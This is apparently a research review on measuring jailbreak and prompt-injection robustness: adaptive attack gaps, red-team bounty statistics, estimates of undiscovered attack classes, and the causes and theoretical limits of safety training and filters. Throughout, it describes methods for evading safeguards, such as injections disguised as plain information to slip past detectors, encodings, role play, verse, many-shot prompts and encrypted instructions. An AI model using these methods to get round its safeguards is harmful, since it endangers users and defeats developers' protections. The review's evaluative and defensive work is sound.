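The difference between a defence's attack success rates in adaptive and static tests is often called the static-to-adaptive gap. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) automates the adaptive half of the measurement so that others can repeat it. The language model Gemini 3.1 Pro receives a ranked list of earlier injections with their success counts, analyses why they worked or failed, and writes a new one. After six rounds, the best new injection counts as the result. This attacker gets no information about the agent or the defence except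 the success counts, so it is much weaker than the one Nasr and colleagues used.

Ma and colleagues tested ten defences on five models. The table shows results for four of the models, with no defence and with three of the defences. Each cell gives the success rate of the fixed attack, then of the generated attack.

| Defence | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
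|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6% → 52.4% | 50.4% → 34.7% | 22.6% → 16.5% | 0.3% → 1.8% |
| PIGuard | 0.0% → 28.0% | 0.0% → 4.6% | 0.0% → 10.5% | 0.0% → 0.8% |
| DataFilter | 12.6% → 33.4% | 14.4% → 26.5% | 2.3% → 14.7% | 0.0% → 1.5% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% → 0.0% | 0.3% → 0.3% | 0.8% → 0.5% | 0.3% → 0.5% |

PIGuard scored a perfect 0.0% against the fixed attack on every model, but its gap ranged from 0.8 to 28 points. It deletes sentences that look like instructions to the agent. Ma and colleagues describe a case in which PIGuard let through a generated injection that presented the attacker's goal as ordinary information, in the style of the surrounding document, and contained no such sentences. CaMeL, which limits what the agent may do instead of trying to detect malicious text, had scores that hardly changed on any model.

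The gap also depends on the user's task. With PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, the generated attacks succeeded in 17.3% of cases where the user had spelled out exactly what to do, and in 54.2% of cases where the user had told the agent to follow whatever a document said, although there were only 24 cases of the second kind. A benchmark with more open-ended tasks would show a larger gap for the same defence.

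The generated attacks did worse than the fixed one in 15 of the 50 combinations of five models with either no defence or one of nine defences (all except ROPE). In ten of the 15, the fixed attack already succeeded at least 13.9% of the time, and in the other five the difference was at most 1.5 percentage points. Ma and colleagues explain that they did not let the program return an old injection, even when the old one was better. A real attacker could use whichever attack worked better, so the higher of the two success rates is the better estimate of the danger.

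He and colleagues report the gap as a single average, which is harder to interpret. They tested seven defences with fixed attacks and six kinds of adaptive attack, then compared the most successful fixed attack on each defence with the most successful adaptive one. On Qwen3-4B, the average attack success rate across the defences rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, it rose by a smaller 11.5 points.

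However, to save money, they ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on only 40, which they call a "vulnerable subset". If the fixed attacks would also have done better on those 40 cases, part of the gap comes from the choice of cases. The other experiments make it plausible that success rose, but 20 points is not a reliable estimate of the increase.

The score also depends on the strength of the attacker. Ma and colleagues gave four earlier adaptive methods the same number of tries as their own, AutoDojo. Against PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, the best of the four succeeded 18.1% of the time, compared with 28.0% for AutoDojo. Doubling AutoDojo's rounds from six to twelve raised its rate to 30.8%. Telling AutoDojo why each injection had failed and how PIGuard had scored it lowered the rate to 23.4%, apparently because AutoDojo then focused on evading the detector and wrote injections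 that the agent was less likely to follow. An adaptive test therefore shows only the minimum an attacker can achieve, and a better attacker might succeed more often against the same defence.

The defence that He and colleagues invented kept the success rate of all six kinds of adaptive attack below 10%. This result should be read with caution, because they chose and ran those attacks themselves. The inventors of most of the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had also reported good results.

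### How hard would a real attacker have to try?

Part of the gap comes from how researchers count successes. AgentDojo's fixed test gives an attack one try at each scenario, while Nasr and colleagues count a scenario as broken if any of up to 800 tries succeeds. The search program seldom needed that many. When it succeeded, the median number of tries before the first success was between 13 and 110, depending on the model and defence.

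CAISI took five tasks that an attacker might set, such as running a malicious program, and repeated each attack 25 times without changing it. The average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every attack had had the same independent 57% chance on each try, each would almost certainly have succeeded at least once in 25 tries. Some must have failed every time, so repetition helps an attacker a great deal but can't fully replace a better attack.

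Most individual attempts by people fail. In the competition that Nasr and colleagues held, between 0.0% and 2.4% of submissions against MELON succeeded, depending on the model. These figures include attempts by beginners and bulk submitters, so they understate what an expert can do. They still suggest that a casual attacker who tries once or twice will probably fail, even against a defence that a determined crowd can break.

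CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports the same contrast in a larger competition, where over 400 people made more than 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 leading models. Every model failed at least once, but some failed far more often than others.

Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how hard it was to break. This is standard practice in computer security, but it means a 95% success rate does not predict what will happen to ordinary users. The researchers say detectors are useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks. Account monitoring, which these experiments do not simulate, might also catch someone who makes hundreds of failed attempts on a commercial service.

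Attacks can succeed much less often when they have a smaller budget and a stronger target. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) tested a method in which one language model writes injections and refines the most promising ones based on the target's responses. They used 80 pairs from AgentDojo, each combining a user's task with an attacker's task. The method succeeded about 45% of the time against Qwen3-4B but at most 4.7% of the time against GPT-5. Tramèr also worked on the study of the twelve defences, so the two sets of results do not come from rival research groups.

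The 4.7% is an average over all attempts. Hofer and colleagues ran the whole process four times, and over those runs they broke 30% of the task pairs at least once. A company can use the average to estimate how often an attack will get through, but the 30% is more relevant if even one success would be unacceptable.

Attacks developed on a free model mostly failed against commercial ones. Hofer and colleagues used GCG to optimise injections on Qwen3-4B and then tried them unchanged on other models. The injections kept much of their effect on larger Qwen models, but succeeded less than 2% of the time against GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and at most 7.7% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the larger competition, CAISI found that attacks developed against the more robust models often worked on weaker ones, but not the other way round, so an attacker who wants to break a robust model usually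 has to develop the attack on a robust one.

Attacks also take less effort as the attacker's tools improve. A single injection meant to work across many tasks succeeded against GPT-5 0.4% of the time when Hofer and colleagues used GPT-5 Mini to write it, and 4.7% of the time when they used GPT-5 itself. Attackers can now use much stronger models than either, so a deployed model that passed an adaptive test a year ago might fail the same test today, even if it hasn't changed.

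## Can the number of undiscovered classes be estimated from those found?

When an adaptive test ends, the tester has a record of failed attempts and, usually, some successful ones, and wants to know how much the search missed. Ecologists face the same problem when they survey the species in a forest, and statisticians have developed several methods for it. Each method makes assumptions about how people choose what to try, and these often don't hold in red-teaming.

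### What a run of failures can rule out

The simplest method, the rule of three, applies when a search has found nothing. Suppose that every attempt has the same chance *p* of success, and that the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one gives no information about the result of another. The chance that a single attempt fails is 1 − *p*, so the chance that *n* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* were large, a long run of failures would be very unlikely. The upper bound is the value of *p* at which the run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

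(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*. The equation therefore reduces to *np* ≈ 3, or *p* ≈ 3/*n*. After 100 failures the bound is about 3%, and after 1,000 it is about 0.3%. The true chance may be far lower, or zero.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a run of this kind for the safeguard classifiers on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic offered red-teamers up to $35,000 for a single technique that would get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The red-teamers made about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours, and no technique worked on all eight questions. By the rule of three, the upper bound on the success rate per attempt is 3/198,000, or about 1 in 66,000.

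That figure is reliable only if the attempts were independent. The red-teamers averaged 114 attempts an hour, or one every 32 seconds, so many attempts were probably small changes to the one before. Rewording a failed technique 500 times adds 500 failures to the count but little information. People who share ideas or have read the same papers also tend to fail in the same ways.

Counting larger units of work as single attempts can show how much this matters. The most serious attack in the campaign took its finder 30 hours, and 1,736 hours would allow about 58 attempts of that length.

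| What counts as one independent attempt | Number of attempts | Upper bound on the chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| One query | 198,000 | 1 in 66,000 |
| One hour of work | 1,736 | 1 in 580 |
| One 30-hour effort | 58 | 1 in 20 |

Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. But an agency worried about a determined attacker should probably look at the last row, because such an attacker will work for days rather than send one query.

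The result also depends on what counts as a universal jailbreak. The 30-hour attack worked on more than five of the eight questions. Cunningham and colleagues call it a high-risk vulnerability and don't count it as universal, although the definition they take from earlier research requires success on only a majority of questions. Counting it would give one success instead of none and raise the upper bound per query to about 1 in 42,000.

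The new system had one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 queries, or 0.005 per thousand. Anthropic's summary of the work, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, describes this as the lowest rate of any technique the company has evaluated. The oldest of the four systems in the study had 13 vulnerabilities of this kind in 695,000 queries. At that rate, 198,000 queries would produce 3.7 on average, and the chance of seeing one or none would be about 12%. The new system is probably better than the oldest one, but this comparison is weak evidence for it. The system just before the new one had five in 569,000 queries. The same calculation gives a chance of nearly 50%, so the counts don't show whether the new system is better than that one.

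The bound also covers only the kinds of attack that the red-teamers tried. For the system with 569,000 queries, nobody in the bounty programme found a technique that worked on all eight questions, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1 in 190,000, much tighter than the bound for the newer system. Yet expert red-teamers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and a great deal of effort. The bound may still have been correct for attempts by bounty hunters, but the experts made a different kind of attempt.

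### Classes that appear once or twice

A search that has found attacks provides more data for an estimate than one that has found none. Suppose a red team has recorded 400 successful attacks and sorted them into 25 classes. Some classes appeared dozens of times, three appeared twice, and six appeared once.

The Good–Turing method, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, estimates the chance that the next successful attack will belong to a class nobody has seen. To see how it works, take one of the 400 attacks away and check whether its class still appears among the other 399. For 394 of the attacks, it does. For the six attacks that are alone in their class, it doesn't, so each of them would have been a discovery if it had come last. The estimate is therefore:

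classes seen once ÷ successful attacks = 6/400 = 1.5%

Chao1, named after the statistician Anne Chao, estimates how many classes are still unseen. Imagine that all the rare classes are equally rare, and that each would appear λ times on average in a sample of this size. Probability theory then fixes the proportions. For every class that never appears, there should be λ classes that appear once and λ²/2 that appear twice. Dividing the number seen twice by the number seen once should give λ/2. In the example this is 3/6, so λ is 1, and there should be as many unseen classes as classes seen once, which is six. The general formula, where *f*₁ is the number of classes seen once and *f*₂ the number seen twice, is:

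unseen classes ≥ *f*₁² / (2*f*₂) = 36/6 = 6

The full version also multiplies the result by (*n* − 1)/*n*, which makes almost no difference with 400 attacks. The result is a minimum because rare classes are not all equally rare, and the rarest are the most likely to have been missed.

If attacks keep coming from the same source, about 98.5% of the successful ones will belong to classes already on the list. But the list contains 25 of at least 31 classes, so it covers at most about 81% of them. The 98.5% figure is the relevant one for a company estimating how much of its ordinary misuse it recognises. The 81% figure matters more if attackers can seek out classes that aren't on the list.

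Both results depend heavily on how finely the team divides its classes. The table shows three ways reviewers might sort the same 400 attacks.

| How reviewers sort the attacks | Classes found | Seen once | Seen twice | Chance that the next is new | Unseen classes, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the example | 25 | 6 | 3 | 1.5% | 6 |
| Two of the one-off attacks join common classes | 23 | 4 | 3 | 1.0% | 3 |
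| Six attacks leave common classes for new ones of their own | 31 | 12 | 3 | 3.0% | 24 |

Classifying eight of 400 attacks differently changes the estimated number of unseen classes from 3 to 24. Some classification rules make the methods unusable. For example, if sources are counted under Damianakis and Psounis's three-source rule, no class can appear only once or twice, so the Good–Turing estimate would be zero whatever attackers were doing. The 18% novelty rate from the Palo Alto Networks audit is not a substitute, because it is based on claims of invention rather than classes that appear once.

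### Attackers who look for something new

Good–Turing and Chao1 treat the attacks as a random sample. The next attack has to come from the same source as the earlier ones, and nobody may direct it towards or away from the known classes. This assumption fails because attackers and the people who pay them choose which classes to pursue or avoid.

Suppose the developer in the example blocks all 25 known classes perfectly. Every successful attack must then come from an unseen class, so the share from unseen classes rises from 1.5% to 100%, although the number of classes hasn't changed. An attacker who avoids known methods creates the same problem without any blocking. The 1.5% forecast assumes that people carry on as before, and it can't be used to estimate how long someone looking for a new class would take to find one.

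Incentives within the red team can push the estimates either way. If a bounty pays only for new tricks, people will use each trick once, so many classes will appear only once and both methods will tend to overestimate what is missing. If it pays for every success, people will copy whatever works. Another 400 copies of the most common attack would halve the Good–Turing estimate to 0.75%, even though the team had learned nothing new. Chao1 would hardly change, because it depends on the rare classes. But if the team instead copied an attack from a class seen only once, the number of such classes would fall to five and the Chao1 estimate to about four.

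A more basic limit is that neither method counts a class of attack that nobody on the team would ever think of, because it cannot appear in the sample however long the test runs. New classes also become possible as models change. Long-context attacks, for example, were impossible on models that accepted only short prompts, so even a perfect estimate for those models would have left them out.

For these reasons, a high estimate is more useful than a low one. If the team tried to sample widely and a quarter of its classes appeared only once, that is good evidence that its list is incomplete. If every class it found appeared many times, the list may be complete, or the team may have run out of ideas.

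### The precedent in software testing

These methods are better suited to fuzzing, a kind of software testing in which a program feeds huge numbers of randomly altered inputs to other software to make it fail. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies them by treating each input as an animal and each path an input takes through the code as a species. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018), which summarises the approach, notes that the Good–Turing estimate works whatever the mix of common and rare species.

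Böhme's main example is a week-long run of AFL, a popular fuzzer, on a library that reads image files. The table shows how the estimates changed. The totals for 12 and 24 hours come from applying the Chao1 formula to Böhme's counts.

| Time | Inputs | Paths found | Seen once | Seen twice | Chance that the next input finds a new path | Estimated total paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 63.6 million | 4,944 | 447 | 70 | 7 in a million | about 6,400 |
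| 24 hours | 124.8 million | about 5,100 | 95 | 42 | 0.8 in a million | about 5,200 |
| 7 days | 973 million | 5,392 | – | – | – | 5,408 |

The fuzzer ran for a week without crashing the library. From the estimates, a tester can also say that the fuzzer has found nearly all the paths it can find, and that another input is very unlikely to reach a new one. A crash on an undiscovered path must be at least as unlikely.

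The example also shows why the time since the last discovery is a poor guide. At the 12-hour mark, AFL had last found a new path 18 minutes earlier. At 24 hours, it had found one just 31 seconds earlier, even though new paths had become about nine times rarer. Böhme found that estimates based on this interval could swing by a factor of up to 10,000, often several times a minute. For the same reason, a few months without a new class of jailbreak offers little reassurance.

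Even here the estimates were wrong. The 12-hour estimate was nearly a fifth too high, although Chao1 is supposed to give a minimum, and the 24-hour estimate was lower than the number of paths AFL later found. A likely reason is that AFL doesn't sample purely at random, but builds on inputs that have already led to new paths. That can also make coverage jump suddenly. Ten minutes into the run, AFL had executed 70.5% of the library's statements. The forecast from a related formula was 71.7% five minutes later, but the actual figure was 83.3%. A red team that has just found a productive new idea might see a similar jump, which couldn't be predicted from its earlier record.

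Böhme tested the methods on six programs for a combined 8.2 months and found that the estimates became more accurate with more inputs. Red teams have far less data, with hundreds of successes rather than millions of inputs. They also have no equivalent of the software that identifies each path automatically, so people must classify each attack. Böhme also states that the statistical claims hold only for inputs the fuzzer can generate.

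The closest match in jailbreak testing is an automated attacker that randomly combines techniques from a fixed set, as FAR.AI did with its 67 basic techniques. Good–Turing and Chao1 could reasonably estimate how many effective combinations such a search had missed, but not how many basic techniques were missing from the 67.

Recent red-teaming research pays more attention to variety. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) criticises evaluations that report success rates without adequately considering novelty and the range of categories, and its automated search aims for breadth as well as success. *CoFiBreak* (2026), which uses a reward for diversity to improve multi-turn jailbreaks, cites an ecology guide to measuring species richness. Rewarding variety helps a search find more classes, but estimating how many it missed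 requires a count of how often each class appeared. Cunningham and colleagues describe two classes of attack on their oldest system and report 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in it, but do not give the number in each class. Developers could publish such counts with little effort and without revealing anything about how the attacks work.

### Forecasting from near misses

The rule of three treats every failed attempt alike, but some come close to succeeding. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so a prompt it refuses once might get a harmful answer on the thousandth try. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses these near misses to predict model failures that a small test has not produced.

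The method begins by measuring each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer will show the unwanted behaviour. Most of these probabilities are tiny, but the largest ones grow in a regular way as more prompts are tested. Suppose the most effective of 100 prompts works one time in a million (10⁶), and the most effective of 1,000 works one time in 10,000 (10⁴). The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. The method assumes that it will shrink by about a third with each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts.

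| Number of prompts | Exponent | Chance that the most effective prompt works | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | about 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | about 1 in 60 | Forecast |

In practice, Jones and colleagues fit the trend to the ten most effective prompts in the test rather than to two points. They tested the method on requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using a language model to write 100,000 prompts for each. In most of these experiments, they measured the probability that the tested model would produce one particular harmful sentence, which takes much less computation than sampling and judging whole answers.

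Forecasts based on 900 prompts predicted the effectiveness of the most effective of 90,000 to within a factor of ten 86% of the time. Across all settings, the share was 72% and the average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 orders of magnitude), so some forecasts were far off. The forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous error, 34% of the time. A simpler method that modelled the whole range of prompts, instead of only the most effective ones, was too low 72% of the time.

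This could help a developer who has tested a model on a thousand prompts and expects a million similar ones after release. It can also reveal a risk that isn't obvious from any single prompt, because even when each prompt has a very small chance of success, the chance that at least one of many succeeds can be large.

Jones and colleagues made forecasts for up to about a thousand times as many prompts as they tested. However, they assume that prompts after release come from the same distribution as the test prompts, and they studied attackers who don't adapt to the model. The method therefore estimates how often known kinds of prompt will eventually succeed. A new class of attack changes the distribution, so the old trend may not continue.

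### How long does an expert need?

A tester can measure how long a skilled person takes to find a jailbreak instead of counting classes. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart, in both of which the institute's experts found a universal jailbreak for biological misuse. Finding one took 10 minutes of expert time in the earlier system and more than seven hours in the later one, about 40 times as long.

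UK AISI says the 10-minute attack used a publicly known weakness, while the seven-hour attack required the experts to develop a new universal jailbreak. A fixed test made up of public attacks might therefore have caught the weakness in the earlier system but missed the one in the later system. UK AISI doesn't say whether the new jailbreak used a new mechanism, so it may have been a variant of a known attack.

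A single time gives a very uncertain estimate of the average. If an expert is equally likely to succeed in any hour of work, one success after seven hours is compatible with an average anywhere from about 2 hours to about 280. The comparison between the systems is more reliable. If they were equally hard to break, there would be only about a 2% chance of the later one taking at least 42 times as long.

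The time taken to find a jailbreak also applies only to the subject and system tested. UK AISI found that jailbreaks were often much easier to find outside biological misuse, even on the same model, and that basic public attacks still worked on some recent systems.

Averages can mislead if they include only the people who succeeded. On the oldest system that Cunningham and colleagues tested, four attacks worked on all eight questions, and their finders reported spending an average of 27 hours on them. On the newest system, the red-teamers spent about 1,736 hours in total and found one high-risk attack, which took 30 hours. Comparing only the 27 and 30 hours would suggest almost no improvement and hide how rarely anyone succeeded on the newest system. A useful report would give both the time successful attackers needed and the total time the group spent.

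When the attacker is a program, testing effort can be measured in attempts instead of hours. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how well the model resists multi-turn attacks as the attacker's budget grows. With a budget of *n* attempts, the model passes only if it withstands all *n*. If each attempt had an independent 0.1% chance of success, the model would survive 100 attempts about 90% of the time and 1,000 attempts about 37% of the time. A measured pass rate that fell more slowly would suggest that later attempts mostly repeat earlier failures, so such results also give a rough check on the independence that the rule of three assumes. OpenAI tested the model without its production classifiers and used attackers that were not used in its training.

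The time and money needed for an attack measure how difficult it is, which is often what a government wants to know, and measuring them doesn't require anyone to agree on what a class is. But they don't show how many jailbreaks remain after the first. UK AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested by December 2025, so if a bounty programme finds none, it is safer for an agency to assume that one exists and the participants missed it. The effort needed to find one also depends on the attacker's tools. In February 2026, UK AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so the hours its experts needed in 2025 may greatly overstate the time an attack takes now.

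## Can the next class be predicted from those already known?

Estimating how many classes are missing doesn't reveal what they are. To test a safeguard against an attack that nobody has used, a tester has to predict the attack, mainly from known ones. If known attacks share a few causes or reuse the same parts, testers might be able to work out what comes next.

### Two causes of jailbreaks

The best-known explanation of jailbreaks, *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), traces them to two weaknesses in safety training. NIST attributes the failure of trained refusals to the same two weaknesses.

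Wei and colleagues call one of them competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests. An attacker can make these aims conflict, so the model can refuse only by ignoring a harmless-looking instruction or writing very unlikely text. The gossiping librarian in the detective-novel example works this way, because the chatbot's training to play along conflicts with its training to keep the ending secret.

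The other is mismatched generalisation. A model learns from a wide range of text, but its safety training covers much less. If the publisher trained the chatbot to keep secrets only in English, a reader might get the ending by asking in Welsh.

Wei and colleagues tested 30 methods, most of them based on these two ideas, on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, leading models in 2023. They used 32 harmful requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's red-teaming. To check the first explanation, they took two attacks and changed only the part meant to create the conflict. On GPT-4, one attack's success rate fell from 22% to 6%, and the other's from 25% to 0%. The sample is small, but the explanation predicts these drops.

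For mismatched generalisation, the most telling evidence is a comparison with GPT-3.5 Turbo, a less capable model.

| Method | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular role-play prompt | 97% | 75% | 0% |
| Request in a common encoding | 3% | 34% | 38% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo was safer than GPT-4 against encoded requests only because it usually couldn't understand them. GPT-4 could understand them, but its safety training did not yet cover them. Someone building a test suite for GPT-3.5 Turbo would have had good reason to leave encodings out.

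Role-play attacks had a 0% success rate against Claude v1.3, probably because Anthropic had trained it to refuse harmful role play. It even refused a harmless request framed as role play. Yet at least one of the other methods worked for each of the 32 requests, so training against one class of jailbreak did not protect the model from other classes.

### What the two causes foretold

Wei and colleagues expected more capable models to understand more ciphers, and filters less capable than the model to miss content the model could read. They also expected people to use models to generate attacks on the models' own safeguards, as they had already done in some of their experiments. The table compares their paper with classes that became prominent around that time or later.

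| Class | What Wei and colleagues wrote or tested in 2023 |
|---|---|
| Optimised suffixes (2023) | Asked whether access to a model's internals would allow stronger jailbreaks |
| Long-context examples (2024) | Tested a method with a few examples, which succeeded 53% of the time on GPT-4 and never on Claude v1.3 |
| Multi-turn escalation (2024) | Listed conversations of several rounds as an open question |
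| Verse (2025) | Tested a method called "poems", which succeeded 12% of the time on both models |
| Encrypted instructions (2026) | Forecast that better models would follow more ciphers and that weaker filters would miss them |

Only the last row is a forecast. It came true in August 2026, when Rony Utevsky of the security company Adversa presented an attack in which a model decrypts hidden instructions that its filters have not read (SC Media, *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts*, 2026). Against the chatbot Grok, the attack was a prompt injection that stole users' data, but the same method also got past safety rules in Google's Gemini.

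An even closer forecast appeared in July 2023, when *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) described a user giving a model with a code interpreter the means to decrypt its input and encrypt its output. *Encrypted Prompts Bypass AI Safety Guardrails in Grok and Gemini* (Townsend, 2026) reports an attack that also relies on decryption in an environment that the system trusts. The instructions reach the model differently, since the attack on Grok used a web page, but this is still probably the best example of anticipation in the strict sense, because a specific, dated description preceded a working attack by three years.

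However, a prediction in a research paper helps only if somebody turns it into a test or a defence. Despite the forecast, the weakness was still present in leading products in 2026, and Grok was still leaking data in August although its developer had known about the problem since June.

New capabilities are perhaps the most useful warning sign of a new class of jailbreak. Long-context attacks, also called many-shot attacks, became possible when models began to accept very long prompts. Models that use tools and run code can encounter instructions hidden in web pages or files, and can decode material that a filter treats as meaningless text. *From LLMs to MLLMs* (2024) attributes jailbreaks to the same two causes in models that accept images as well as text.

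Before any attack appears, a tester can check each new language, file type or tool a model gains by sending a standard set of forbidden requests through it and seeing whether the refusal rate falls. The model can also suggest ways to disguise the requests. When Wei and colleagues had models invent such disguises, Claude v1.3 rediscovered an encoding that the researchers were already using, and GPT-4 produced altered spellings in Spanish. But Wei and colleagues warn that capabilities can emerge unpredictably, and testers can't run this check on a capability they don't know the model has.

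The two causes are less useful for choosing between possible attacks, because almost any jailbreak fits one or the other. A tester needs to know which unusual form of request will get past a model's safety training, and the two causes only support the prediction that some form will. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls them a prominent hypothesis and says that researchers still don't understand well enough why safeguards fail under particular attacks. Wei and colleagues could confirm their explanation only indirectly, because OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish how they train their models.

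### New attacks from old parts

*Adversarial Déjà Vu* (2025), which divides attacks by date, argues that new jailbreaks recombine a limited set of known skills. If so, a tester with the complete set could produce future attacks by combining those skills.

Nasr and colleagues' search program succeeded without needing any strategy that was new to the researchers, which gives some support to the idea that the next class can be predicted from known ones. Testers don't always need to guess the right combination of techniques, since random combinations of FAR.AI's 67 basic techniques exposed much the same weak points as combinations chosen by experts.

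Pairs of techniques are few enough to test completely. If order and wording are ignored, 67 techniques form 2,211 pairs. Trying every pair on 32 requests would take about 71,000 prompts, roughly three times as many as the draft AILuminate Jailbreak benchmark sends to each model. But there are 47,905 sets of three and more than 9.6 million sets of five, and the strongest combination that Wei and colleagues tested had at least five parts.

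The success rates of individual techniques also don't reliably predict the success rate of their combination. The next table shows how one of Wei and colleagues' combinations performed as techniques were added. The "expected" row is a simple estimate of the chance that at least one of the three techniques would work if their successes were independent.

| Attack | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
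| Technique A (competing objectives) | 22% | 0% |
| Technique B (competing objectives) | 25% | 16% |
| Encoding (mismatched generalisation) | 34% | 38% |
| Expected for the three together | 61% | 48% |
| Actual result for the three together | 56% | 66% |
| With a constraint on style added | 69% | 84% |
| With constraints on content and format also added | 94% | 81% |

The guess was slightly too high for GPT-4 and much too low for Claude v1.3. The last addition raised the success rate by 25 points on GPT-4 but made almost no difference on Claude, where one fewer request succeeded. The combinations did not work at all on GPT-3.5 Turbo because the model could not follow such complicated prompts. Somebody who knew every part could have predicted that combinations would be dangerous, but not which one would work best on each model.

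Blocking each technique separately also doesn't show that a model can resist them in combination. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that techniques a model resists one at a time can succeed together, because the combination is less like anything in the safety training. A suite that tests each technique alone would miss such attacks even if it included every technique they combine.

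A related problem is that a known method's early score can give no sign of how well it will work later, as with verse. In 2023, the "poems" method ranked well below encodings and popular role-play prompts on GPT-4, so a tester with room for only ten methods would have dropped it. Two years later, Bisconti and colleagues got harmful answers to 43% of requests in verse across 25 newer models. The two studies' success rates aren't comparable, because they used different models and requests, and perhaps a different technique.

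Dividing attacks by date is a sensible way to test the recombination argument, since a list of skills drawn from all known attacks is bound to fit them. Even then, describing a later attack in terms of older skills is much easier than predicting it, because somebody has already shown that this combination, out of millions, works. The Palo Alto Networks audit had the same difficulty, since its empty cells indicated plausible attacks but not which ones would matter.

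### Why rare behaviour can still be elicited

Predicting attacks would matter less if a safeguard could be proved to stop all of them. Several groups of theorists have studied whether this is possible, with mostly negative results.

In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) proved that, within their framework, some prompt will always bring out a behaviour that training has made rare but not removed, however rare it is. They treat the model as a mixture of two sources of text, one well behaved and one badly behaved. Before the user types anything, the bad source has a very small weight, α. The prompt is evidence about which source the text comes from, so each sentence typical of the bad source increases that source's weight.

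Suppose α is one in a million, and each sentence the attacker adds is 20 times as likely to come from the bad source as from the good one. Each sentence then multiplies the odds in favour of the bad source by 20.

| Sentences in the prompt | Odds for the bad source | Weight of the bad source |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1,000,000 | 0.0001% |
| 4 | 0.16 to 1 | 14% |
| 5 | 3.2 to 1 | 76% |
| 6 | 64 to 1 | 98% |

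In the theorem, a prompt of this many sentences is enough:

(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4) / β

Here β measures how strongly each sentence distinguishes the bad source from the good one, and ε is how closely the attacker wants the model's behaviour to match the bad source. In the example, β is the natural logarithm of 20, or about 3. Because the formula uses the logarithm of α, the attacker would need only two or three more sentences if the behaviour were a thousand times rarer.

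Wolf and colleagues tried this on a version of Meta's Llama 2. For one behaviour they studied, a lack of agreeableness, about three sentences were enough to reverse the model's usual conduct. They could not isolate the model's real "bad source", so they trained a copy to behave badly and used text from that copy instead.

Three extensions of the theorem cover common precautions. If the developer puts a protective instruction before the user's prompt, the attacker needs a longer prompt, in proportion to the instruction's length. In a conversation, the model's own refusals count as evidence for the good source, so the attacker has to write more to outweigh them. If the developer generates several answers and keeps the best one, the prompt length needed grows only logarithmically with the number of answers.

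The proof assumes that the model behaves like such a mixture, with two sources that stay distinguishable as the prompt grows, and that the attacker can write as long a prompt as necessary. Wolf and colleagues point out that limiting prompt length could therefore act as a guardrail in theory, but models that accept very long prompts lose most of that protection. Many-shot attacks resemble the method in the proof because they fill the prompt with examples of the behaviour the attacker wants. The theorem doesn't apply to behaviour that training has removed completely, but no finite number of failed attempts can show that a behaviour's probability is exactly zero.

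Since the theorem concerns the model alone, a developer might hope to make up for its weakness with a separate filter.

### Judging text by its meaning

Glukhov and colleagues examined filters that judge whether text is acceptable based on its meaning. They begin with programs, which a model can write on request. Rice's theorem implies that no method can determine from code alone, for every possible program, whether the program will behave acceptably. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not strictly apply to real machines, because it assumes unlimited memory. They argue that the problem is still difficult in practice, citing the long struggle to detect malicious software.

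Their second result does apply to texts of limited length. Suppose the detective-novel chatbot answers a reader with "Rain is likely in Leeds." Under a code they have agreed on, this could mean that the butler did it. A filter that reads only the answer and doesn't know the code cannot detect that meaning. Any harmless sentence could stand for a forbidden one under some code, so a filter that must catch every coded message has to block everything.

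For this to work, the model must be able to apply whatever code the user describes, and the filter must not know which codes the user can read. Models make mistakes with complicated codes, although Glukhov and colleagues note that a code interpreter can do the encoding for them. Many filters also see the user's prompt, which might reveal the code. An attacker who doesn't know the answer in advance will usually need a general-purpose code, and ordinary encryption produces text that looks random. A developer could block unreadable answers if it accepted some false positives, so the result limits a real filter much less than "block everything or nothing" suggests.

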